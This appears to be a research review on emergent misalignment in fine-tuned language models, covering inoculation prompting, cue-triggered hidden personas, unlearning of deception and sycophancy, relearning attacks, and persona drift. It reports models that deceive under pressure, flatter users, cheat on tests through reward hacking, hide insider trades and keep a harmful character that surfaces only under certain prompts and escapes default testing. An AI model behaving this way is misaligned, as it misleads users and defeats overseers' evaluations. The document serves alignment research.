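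Training on harmless conversations penalises the easy solution of behaving badly everywhere, so the model does better if it learns to tell prompts that look like code from other prompts. But nothing in the data teaches it to limit the harm to security flaws when a prompt looks like code. The model can therefore learn a character that is harmful on many subjects but appears mainly when prompts look like code.

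Harmless training worked much better when it came after the insecure-code training. The team took GPT-4o models already trained on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. With the code template, the rate fell to 0.41%, which is still about ten times the rate without it, and those answers came mostly from two of the eight questions. The template still has some effect, but this is weak evidence for a whole second character.

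The remaining effect may be larger in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and others in which models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer wants to keep only part of what a flawed dataset teaches. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, where the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. The developer leaves the answers unchanged, gives every training example a system prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish, and removes the prompt after training. When Tan and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, the model answered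 new questions in English, often in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one of their datasets, the user's guess was always correct, so training on it taught the model to agree with the user as well as to do mathematics. Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training reduced how much of it the model learned, without much loss of ability. However, the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for, and in some cases the method made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

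Tan and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each harmful training example. This substantially reduced misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes in art.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4.1, then tried other system prompts. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers again when the prompt told them to be truth-seeking, or direct and honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. This comparison matters because the inoculation prompt itself asks for malice, and a model with no harmful training might comply.

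The same problem affects the control in which users ask for insecure code for a security course. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers presented the questions as material for a class. With the same framing, the rate for GPT-4o trained on this data was only 0.3%.

A system prompt that contradicts the inoculation prompt can still bring out the trained character. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, and on 3,000 harmless examples. The inoculation prompt, a system prompt used during training, told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When this prompt was removed, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. When it was restored,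 the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial when the system prompt said never to adopt an unexpected character.

The name a model gives itself is a poor measure of its character, as the "Who am I?" test showed for another Hitler model. Here too, the inoculation prompt changed the model's conduct much less than the name it gave, raising misaligned answers only from 6% to 13%. Not all of the sensitivity comes from inoculation. When models trained without it were told to be funny when role-playing, the rate at which they called themselves Hitler also rose, from 31% to 69%.

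### Two explanations of inoculation

One explanation is that the prompt accounts for the bad behaviour, so training has little reason to change the default character. Suppose a model gives probability p to the next token of a training answer. Standard fine-tuning then raises that token's score with a force proportional to

1 − p

In an invented example, a harmful token has a probability of 0.2 without the inoculation prompt and 0.9 with it. The force with which training pushes the model toward that token is one minus the token's probability, so the prompt reduces it from 0.8 to 0.1. The persona selection model gives a similar account, as it did for insecure code requested for a course.

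Alternatively, the model may learn the bad character but tie it to the prompt. Every training example contains the prompt, so none shows how the model should behave without it. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026).

Several findings favour the first explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt describing subtle errors in the model's code prevented emergent misalignment, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. In another experiment, they taught a model to associate a name with a style of writing. A prompt that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after that training. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, although the correlation was noisy.

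Riché and Warncke found evidence for conditionalization by using irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that honey never spoils. In a few experiments, these prompts suppressed unwanted traits as effectively as real inoculation prompts did. In training on insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, while the prompt describing general malice did not. A fact about honey gives no reason to write insecure code, so it probably works only as a marker of the training context.

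The researchers also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases. This often weakened the suppression, and with insecure code it removed the benefit entirely, which suggests that the prompt's meaning was not all that mattered. Fixed prompts also suppressed some traits that the researchers wanted to keep, as one would expect if training had tied all the learned traits to the prompt.

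These experiments used one training run per condition, and the results varied. In the Spanish experiment, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation, when it works well, acts mainly on the unwanted trait, but that conditionalization can make inoculation look more effective than it is.

### What makes a prompt act as a cue

If the second character depends on the training context, researchers should be able to predict which prompts will bring it out. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this with two Qwen2.5 models in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained copies of each model on five kinds of bad advice, always with the inoculation prompt about a malicious assistant. The smaller model's copies gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation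 prompt.

For each candidate prompt t, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations resembled those from its training:

similarity(t) = average over q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation just before the model answers question q under prompt t, and μ is the average activation at that point over the inoculated training examples. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the prompts' text. In a second experiment on writing in capital letters, activations predicted the results even better (0.90 and 0.92), while text similarity was slightly misleading.

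This suggests how a prompt with the opposite meaning can act as a cue, since it may still put the network in a similar state. But the evidence is correlational, because Kwon and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the behaviour changed too.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which training prompts keep a learned behaviour from appearing under other prompts. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four behaviours, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured the distance between each model's average activations under each prompt and under its default prompt. Behaviours tended to stay more confined to their training prompt when that distance was greater, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

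One explanation is that a default persona influences the model in every context, while more specific personas add to it. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" changes the default persona, so the trained behaviour spreads to other contexts. Training under a prompt that evokes a very different character mostly changes that character. On this view, training under a prompt about a malicious assistant works well to keep harmful behaviour from spreading because that character is so unlike the default.

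Zhao and colleagues also tested this by intervention. They first used unrelated web text to train a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt. When they skipped the first step, the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others, a gap that disappeared when they included it. This is better evidence than the correlation, although the first step may have changed more than the distance between the two personas.

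The name "conditional persona" may suggest a cleaner division than the evidence supports. Even with the code template, three quarters of the answers from GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code were not misaligned. The cue makes harmful answers more likely, but it does not reliably replace one character with another. Such a model is inconsistent within a single context as well as between contexts.

### Training on the model's own answers

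If the inoculation prompt fully explained the training answers, a second character would have little left to learn. One way to get closer to this is to train on answers the model itself wrote under the inoculation prompt, which researchers call on-policy data. Dubiński and colleagues compared on-policy data with answers written by another model, mostly using deliberately false answers to trivia questions. They filtered the answers by arbitrary rules, such as excluding words that begin with a certain letter, so that the model would still have something to learn. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt or, for the code data, the classroom framing.

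| Model and training data | Answers by another model | Model's own answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a course | 8.0% | 0.0% |

On-policy data helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek but made almost no difference to Qwen. In another experiment, the team sorted false answers from five models by how unlikely they were under the model being trained. When DeepSeek was trained on the most likely answers, its misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 0.2%. With less likely answers it rose as high as 8.7%, and Qwen showed a similar trend. Both explanations may therefore be right. The prompt accounts for part of an answer, and the part it doesn't account for can become tied to the prompt.

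Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment. The reasoning can include an innocent motive for a false answer, such as playing a game in which the user wants wrong answers. When DeepSeek learned from false answers with such reasoning, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in the earlier experiment without reasoning. Misalignment was still only 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left its empty tags, so the innocent motive can't account for most of the improvement.

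These findings may explain why inoculation has worked well at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model reasons before giving answers it writes itself. The team tested the model without the inoculation prompt. Zhao and colleagues had less success with inoculation in reinforcement learning on programming problems. Qwen3-4B still cheated in 23% to 45% of its answers, depending on the prompt, compared with 42% to 55% without inoculation.

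### Sealing the cue

Another approach is to accept that inoculation leaves a cue and train the model to ignore it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues did this with three Llama and Qwen models trained on bad advice. They collected about 200 answers from each inoculated model without the inoculation prompt, when it behaved well, and then trained the model to give the same answers with the prompt present.

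For models trained on dangerous sports advice, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 29–40% to almost zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead helped only partly. The repair also worked for most of 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect persona descriptions. The main exception was an explicit request for malice, which still had some effect on models trained on medical or financial advice.

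This directly repairs coherence between contexts, because it trains the model to answer alike with and without the cue. The developer has to know the cue and choose the right answers to copy, since the same procedure run in reverse would spread the bad character. The additional prompts were mostly instructions or persona descriptions, so it is unclear whether the repair would also work for an answer format such as the code template.

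### Showing the model where each trait belongs

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, try to prevent the problem during training. They argue that ordinary inoculation fails partly because every example has the same prompt, so the training data don't show which traits should depend on that prompt. Their method, stratified inoculation, needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These have varied prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated facts and negations of the inoculation prompt. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

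The team tested six pairs of traits, such as adding historical context (wanted) and giving dangerous sports advice (unwanted). Clean examples made up 5% of the available data, but the team repeated them to fill a quarter of the training set. For all six pairs, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Emergent misalignment was lower for all three pairs that involved harmful advice.

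Repeating the clean examples under the usual inoculation prompt helped less, so some of the improvement comes from varying the prompts. An earlier post by the team reported that the unwanted trait became no more common than in a model trained only on clean data, but the full paper reports that it remained somewhat more common.

The unwanted trait spread much more when harmful examples got into the clean set by mistake, but mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little damage. A developer should therefore treat doubtful examples as harmful. The experiments had clean and harmful versions of each answer by design, so they don't show how well the method works when an imperfect classifier sorts real data.

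The inoculation prompt still brings out the unwanted trait. Pairing the prompt with some clean answers weakens this effect roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers. Researchers also tied the trait to a password that a developer could remove from users' requests. This makes the second character harder to reach but leaves it in the model.

Other substitutes for a fixed prompt have had mixed results. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a separate LoRA adapter expresses the unwanted trait during training, and the developer removes it afterwards. This method left substantially fewer unexpected cues than inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used prompts built around an invented token. Every cue it tested raised misalignment, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent this.

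Protecting the default persona can widen the difference between the two characters. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on examples of reward hacking while penalizing changes to its answers under its default prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty reduced cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but cheating under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 74.2%. A developer who tested only the default prompt would have missed the cheating under the training prompt.

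### Testing with the training data in mind

Tests of an edited model should resemble the editing data and vary the subject, answer format and system prompt separately, because any of these can act as a cue. If a developer uses a mixture of essay reviews and ordinary conversations to teach a model to be frank, it may be frank about essays and still flatter people about their business plans. Researchers have mostly studied harmful cases, but the experiments with Spanish, capital letters and goblins show that harmless traits can also depend on context.

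The developer should give the same prompts to the original model and to a benign control. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a prompt has revealed a second character or would have changed any model's answers. The developer should also check the results for each question, because the overall average can hide differences between them. In the insecure-code mixtures, it hid that some questions drew the most misaligned answers at intermediate proportions of insecure code.

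Rare behaviour also requires many samples. If a cue produces misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − 0.0041)ⁿ

This probability is about 34% for 100 answers and reaches 95% at roughly 730. Without the right cue, even 730 answers may reveal nothing.

A developer with access to the model's activations could use the similarity measure from Kwon and colleagues to choose which prompts to test first. The measure also requires the training data or the inoculation prompt. An outside auditor with neither would have to guess which prompts to test, and the cues in these experiments included a fishing trip and an instruction to be honest.

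## What is lost when a disposition is unlearned

Inoculation prompts and harmless training data can leave a bad character in the model, and the right cue brings it out again. Unlearning has the more ambitious aim of removing the behaviour from the weights. Researchers developed it mainly to remove facts, and dispositions are much harder to remove.

### Why a disposition is harder to unlearn than a fact

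A developer can make a model forget a fact by training it to give a low probability to sentences that state the fact, but no particular set of sentences states flattery. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna ask a model which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942. When asked only the question, the model answers Darwin. When a system prompt tells it to keep the user happy and the user guesses Sydney, it tells the user that Sydney is right. The developer wants the model to keep its knowledge of Darwin and can't forbid the word "Sydney", because it is the correct answer to many other questions. The developer has to remove the link between a context (pressure to please) and a behaviour (affirming something false).

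The network also seems to store the two kinds of target differently. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), which compares dangerous knowledge with toxic language, cites earlier work in which DPO made a model less toxic but left the directions that promote toxicity largely in place, because small changes elsewhere routed the activations around them. A disposition can therefore remain available inside a model after it disappears from the model's replies.

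Unlearning facts may disturb a model's character less than unlearning a disposition. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model with a copy that had unlearned Harry Potter. The copy became slightly vaguer and less accurate about other named people and things, but the paper found almost no differences between the two on persona prompts.

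### Four training objectives

Unlearning objectives differ mainly in what they train the model to do instead of the unwanted behaviour. In the formulas below, x is a question, c⁺ is a context that puts pressure on the model, c⁻ is a neutral context, and y_D is a deceptive reply. P is the model's probability of giving a reply, and P₀ is that probability before unlearning.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It makes the deceptive reply less probable by minimising

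L = log P(y_D | x, c⁺)

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of an unwanted reply. This quantity has no lower limit, so training keeps reducing it however improbable the reply has become. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, used gradient ascent on a copy of Qwen3-4B that they had taught to cheat by following hints in multiple-choice questions. Cheating fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model also answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly, so it had mostly lost the ability to answer them at all.

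Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the damage by taking into account how far the probability has already fallen:

r = log P(y_D | x, c⁺) − log P₀(y_D | x, c⁺)

L = −(2/β) · log σ(−βr)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a constant. The force pushing r down is 2σ(βr), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 0, and fades as r falls. With β = 0.1 and r = −50, it is only about 0.013. The force can fade too early for long replies, because r sums the changes over all tokens. A 500-token reply reaches r = −50 when each token has become only about 10% less probable.

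Neither objective specifies what should replace the reply. A model could assign a low probability to one flattering paragraph and still flatter the user in different words. This also limits what Sondej and colleagues' sycophancy test can show, because it measures the probability of particular flattering replies that they held out from training.

Representation misdirection changes the model's activations on the forget set. It minimises

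L = ‖h_f − (h₀_f + k·v)‖² + λ · ‖h_r − h₀_r‖²

where h_f and h_r are the activations on the forget and retain sets, h₀ marks their values before unlearning, v is a target vector and k is its strength. The first term moves the activations on the forget set towards v, and the second keeps the others where they were. Developers usually choose v at random, so that it works like noise.

The remaining objective does specify a replacement. The developer lets the original model answer in the neutral context, then trains it to give the same reasoning, t_H, and honest answer, y_H, under pressure:

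L = −log P(t_H, y_H | x, c⁺)

Tang and Khanna call this counterfactual distillation. If training succeeds completely, then

P(· | x, c⁺) = P₀(· | x, c⁻)

so the model behaves under pressure as it used to behave without it.

### A forget set made from the model's own lies

To compare these objectives, Tang and Khanna built a "contrastive forget set". Each item contains a question, a context that triggers deception, a neutral context, and the model's own replies in both. They kept an item only if the model answered truthfully in the neutral context and contradicted that answer in the other. The forget set therefore consists of lies that this particular model tells, and it needs no human labels.

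Most items paired trivia questions with a system prompt that made agreement the assistant's main objective. Others came from MASK, a test of honesty, and had the model play a role. For example, one model denied as a spokesperson for Purdue Pharma that the company had misled doctors about OxyContin, but admitted it when answering as a plain assistant.

The researchers trained LoRA adapters for two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 ("R1" below), using 500 items for each objective. They then asked each new question three times and flagged it if any answer asserted the false claim. Claude checked the flags, and an answer did not count as deceptive if the model also gave it in the neutral context. The table shows the results for QwQ.

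| Training | Deception | Secrets kept, out of 30 | System-prompt rules followed | Reasoning that mentions the user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| PACT, acknowledgement only | 0.7% | 9 | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| PACT, retain set only | 0.0% | 26 | 94.4% | 40% |
| PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |

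NPO worked less well here than it seems to have, because under pressure the model gave the right answer only 22% of the time, compared with 73% in the neutral context. It often dropped the false claim but kept the flattering tone, for instance by telling users that their intuition was very close to the truth. On R1, NPO halved the deception rate, to 25%. The comparison may be a little unfair to NPO, because its training signal had faded almost completely within the first 50 of 500 steps. Changing the scale fixed this on QwQ, but on R1 it produced fluent text that didn't answer the questions.

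### Context blindness

Counterfactual distillation removed nearly all the deception in both models and left MMLU and GSM8K scores unchanged. But it also taught the model to reason as if the system prompt were not there, a serious side effect that those tests can't detect and that Tang and Khanna call context blindness. The model wrote its training answers without seeing the pressure, so the reasoning in them never mentions it, and the model was then trained on those answers under pressure.

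After the training, the models began to neglect legitimate instructions in system prompts as well as pressure to lie. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction to use no commas, but now did so only 20% of the time. The share of system-prompt rules that R1 followed fell from 82% to 55%. When a system prompt cast a model as a friend who knew about a surprise party, it often answered as an outside assistant and listed the party as one possibility.

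Removing the MASK items didn't restore the model's ability to keep secrets. Those items had been a possible cause, because some of their prompts supplied facts that the honest answers left out. The model could still play roles, write fictional liars, bluff in games and argue an assigned side in a debate about as well as before.

Counterfactual distillation makes a model's statements of fact more consistent across contexts, since they no longer depend on whether someone wants a false answer. But a model with context blindness, which ignores its context, would also pass a test that only checks whether answers stay the same. A developer who measures persona coherence by comparing contexts therefore also needs to check that the model still adapts when it should.

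### Training the model to acknowledge the pressure

To solve this, Tang and Khanna propose pressure-aware counterfactual training, or PACT. It minimises

L = −log P(a, t_H, y_H | x, c⁺) + λ · L_retain

The new element, a, is a short passage at the start of the reasoning. In it, the model notes the system prompt's instruction to agree and the user's suggested answer, then decides to work out the question on its merits. The honest reasoning and answer follow as before. L_retain trains the model on its own earlier responses to harmless system-prompt instructions to use a format, adopt a persona or keep a secret.

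With PACT, deception fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1, and the abilities that counterfactual distillation had damaged stayed close to their original levels. QwQ's accuracy was 73% both with and without pressure. As the table shows, both parts of the method are necessary, because only the acknowledgement keeps the pressure visible in the reasoning and only the retain set saves most of the secrets.

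The retain set included secret-keeping and formatting tasks, and most tests of what survived used new prompts for the same kinds of task. The model could have become worse at other uses of a system prompt, which neither the retain set nor the tests covered. It is also unclear whether the trained acknowledgement would help someone who monitors the reasoning for signs of pressure, because the model may now be repeating a stock phrase.

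PACT also made the models less deferential. On questions QwQ couldn't answer by itself, it accepted correct suggestions from the user 82% of the time before PACT and 30% after. Its acceptance of false suggestions on such questions fell from 58% to 4%. The model can't tell correct suggestions from false ones in these cases, so the change fits an honest character, but it is still a side effect if the developer wanted to remove only dishonest agreement.

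The tests of whether removal extends to other situations used counterfactual distillation, which trains towards the same answers. With no system prompt, agreement with false claims fell from 8.8% to zero in QwQ and from 16.9% to 3.9% in R1. On new MASK questions, the rate of lying in a role roughly halved. In an insider trading simulation, most versions of the training made illegal trades less common. None made the model less likely to conceal a trade once it had made one, so an edited model can be honest about trivia and still hide its own misconduct.

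### Refusals that disappear from other topics

Sometimes a developer wants a model to unlearn caution. A chatbot for doctors, for example, shouldn't refuse every medical question. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B unlearn their refusals on either cybersecurity or a broader category called safety. They then measured refusals in seven areas.

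| Model and unlearned topic | Cybersecurity refusals | Safety refusals | Bias refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral, original | 67% | 94% | 97% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 6% | 64% | 95% |
| Mistral, safety | 10% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen, original | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 10% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen, safety | 13% | 18% | 62% |

Unlearning refusals on cybersecurity had fairly limited effects, while unlearning them on safety weakened refusals almost everywhere. Qwen's MMLU score barely changed in either case. Unlearning safety refusals also made Qwen refuse far fewer harmless requests, 10.5% instead of 51.5%, which most developers would welcome.

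Adding refusals from the other areas as a retain set helped only partly. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, but bias refusals rose only from 40% to 57%. Mushtaq and colleagues describe the spread as emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals and did not test whether the models volunteered malicious advice. A model that refuses less on every topic might simply have a more compliant character that is quite consistent.

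The researchers also looked for a warning sign in the original Mistral model. At an early layer, its cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with its activations on safety prompts, while its safety direction overlapped with its activations on prompts from all the other topics. This pattern matches where refusals were lost, but two interventions are too few to establish a rule, and similar measures of overlap were poor predictors of the side effects of steering.

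Unlearning can separate behaviours that go together. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used NPO on Qwen3.5-9B to unlearn one of two linked behaviours in each of three artificial profiles. After further fine-tuning, the other behaviour appeared in 98% to 100% of responses and the unlearned one in none. These links came from recent training, and links formed in pretraining may be harder to break.

### Side behaviours from the target vector

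In representation misdirection, the target vector itself can cause side effects. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, made several models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but replaced the usual random vector with one that represents a concept such as truthfulness or refusal. They also tried removing the concept from the activations on the forget set, with the target

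h₀ − k · ⟨h₀, v⟩ · v

in which ⟨h₀, v⟩ measures how much of the concept the original activation contains.

Adding the refusal vector to Llama-3-8B raised its refusals of harmless instructions from 4% to 100%, while adding a random vector raised them only to 5%. Removing the refusal vector cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98% to 2%. In Zephyr-7B, adding a truthfulness vector raised the score on one test of truthful answers from 55 to 62, and removing it lowered the score to 40. The forget set contained only technical text, but the model's behaviour changed on everyday requests.

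The choice of v is therefore partly a choice about the model's character, and random vectors can also cause harm. After Mistral had unlearned with a random vector, it gave no usable answer for 93% of the positive reviews whose sentiment it was asked to classify. Dang and colleagues accept that their method may only mask the knowledge rather than erase it.

The results so far come from models trained to unlearn knowledge. Tang and Khanna used two variants of representation misdirection to try to unlearn deception. One made answers under pressure nonsensical in most runs. The other raised the share of questions on which QwQ was flagged for deception from 72% to 87%.

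### Looking for side effects inside the model

A developer can't test for every possible side effect, so it would help to know where to look. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare the model's internal features before and after an edit. Their method, MNEME, runs both versions on about 200 million tokens of general text and trains one network to describe both sets of activations:

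z = TopK(Ψ([a₀; a₁])), â₀ = zD₀, â₁ = zD₁

Here a₀ and a₁ are the activations of the original and edited models. Ψ turns them into a long list of features, and TopK keeps only the strongest, which form z. The matrices D₀ and D₁ reconstruct a₀ and a₁ from z. If a feature contributes much less to the edited model, the edit has probably suppressed it. A language model describes each changed feature from the passages that activate it most.

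Kassem and colleagues used MNEME to predict which MMLU subjects three models did worse on after unlearning hazardous knowledge. Its predictions were 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guesses. The method doesn't need the data used for the edit, which helps outside auditors.

MNEME has been less convincing on changes of character. For emergent misalignment, the researchers report an accuracy of 50% in one place and 68.2% in another, while random guessing scored about 50%. For ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safety, MNEME scored 93%, but GPT-4o scored 94% by guessing what might go wrong. The researchers did not test MNEME on a model that had unlearned a disposition. Context blindness might be especially hard to find this way, because general text contains few system prompts.

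### How long the removal lasts

Even a successful removal can be easy to reverse. Tang and Khanna briefly fine-tuned their unlearned models on deceptive replies. Within ten training steps, the share of questions on which the PACT models made false claims rose from 3% to between 59% and 75% in QwQ, and from 7% to about 78% in R1. This happened even when the deceptive replies were to questions not used in the unlearning. But the versions that had been trained further on the models' own honest answers stayed honest.

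The same ten steps made the original models give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had resisted. Relearning thus seems easier than learning, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference because the models had been hardest to sway on those questions.

Activations from the models trained by counterfactual distillation suggest that the edit is a late-layer correction that a little further training can cancel. In the early layers, pressure changed the activations in nearly the same direction as before the edit, but in a late layer the average shift along the original direction reversed, from +176 to −171 in QwQ. A simple classifier could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones from these activations with at least 93% accuracy, so a context-blind model still represents the pressure even when its written reasoning no longer mentions it.

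He and colleagues compared several methods for the lasting removal of a disposition. They used one model that cheats when the prompt contains a hint and another that gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure code. They targeted the cheating directly, with examples in which a question containing a hint is followed by honest reasoning and the true answer. The broader misbehaviour had no clear trigger, so they used general safety data for it.

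Their own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning. In the standard version, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one's reward, R, compares with the rest of its group:

A = (R − μ) / s

where μ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. Once the model mostly behaves well, it rarely produces a bad start from which it could learn to recover. PEARL therefore makes it continue some replies that the misbehaving model began, cut off at random points, and rewards it for recovering. Each starting point has its own group, so that the easy cases don't drown out the hard ones.

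The table gives results for two versions of GPT-OSS-20B. Originally, one cheated on 70.3% of questions and the other gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time. "Retrained" means after more training on the original bad data. For the harmful-answer version, both kinds of reinforcement learning began with some supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Cheating | Cheating, retrained | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, retrained |
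|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | – | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

PEARL lasted longest here, and it also prevented harmful answers according to judges other than the one that supplied its rewards. Part of its advantage comes from using more samples. When both methods used the same number of samples and no initial fine-tuning, 1.5% of answers after retraining were harmful with standard reinforcement learning and 0.1% with PEARL. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning withstood heavy retraining on cheating better than PEARL, probably because its examples addressed the hint directly.

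Harmless training can also bring a behaviour back. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained on ordinary reasoning examples, cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the version repaired by supervised fine-tuning, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the version repaired with PEARL. Broad misalignment didn't return.

### Durable removal and the use of context

Protecting the removal against retraining can make context blindness worse. Suppose L is the model's loss on honest replies and g is the gradient for learning to deceive. A small relearning step of size η changes the loss to approximately

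L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η · ⟨∇L(θ), g⟩

where θ stands for the weights. Honesty and deception pull the weights in opposite directions on these questions, so the inner product is negative and the loss goes up. Tang and Khanna tried to counter this by simulating relearning during the unlearning itself and training the model to remain honest afterwards.

This worked against brief relearning, after which QwQ made false claims on only 4% of questions and R1 on 11%, but it failed against stronger attacks. It also reduced the models' ability to use context more than counterfactual distillation did on the same data. The share of system-prompt rules they followed fell from 89% to 71% in QwQ and from 64% to 45% in R1, and their reasoning hardly ever mentioned the user. One plausible reason brief relearning had little effect is that training a model to lie under pressure changes it less if it barely responds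 to the pressure.

The researchers applied this protection to counterfactual distillation and haven't yet combined it with PACT, so the trade-off may be avoidable. PEARL might avoid it, but He and colleagues did not test whether their models still followed system prompts or kept secrets. In their cheating experiment, every hint in the repair data pointed to a wrong answer, which could teach a model to reject good hints too.

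The value of a durable removal depends on who can retrain the model. A company that keeps the weights to itself can repeat its tests after each update, so it has little reason to give up the model's use of context to guard against retraining by outsiders. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and none of the removals that Tang and Khanna tested withstood a determined attempt to undo them.

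## How far the persona drifts in long conversations, and how to hold it

Most tests of edited models stop after one or two replies, but a developer who has made a model frank also needs to know whether it is still frank in its thirtieth reply. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of persona drift, used unedited models, but it offers a way to measure drift and a way to limit it.

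### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues studied three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each chat model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the chat model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer over the answers that expressed the role to get a role vector. A role could have one vector for full role-play and another for partial, so each chat model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

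Next, they looked for the directions along which these vectors differ most. Four directions captured 70% of the variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The team calls the space spanned by these directions persona space. In all three models, the first direction runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the roles' positions along it are similar across models (correlations above 0.92). The default Assistant is within 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the other main directions, it is well inside the range.

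The Assistant Axis is a simple difference between averages:

v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully played role vectors)

The axis is largely aligned with the first direction of persona space, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The inner product ⟨h, v⟩ gives the model's position on the axis, and a higher value means the model is closer to its default persona.

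Steering along the axis changes behaviour as expected. When an unsteered Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it said it was a language model made by Alibaba. When steered away from the Assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis also seems to come largely from pretraining. Pretrained models steered towards the Assistant end more often described their purpose as that of a supportive professional, such as a therapist or consultant.

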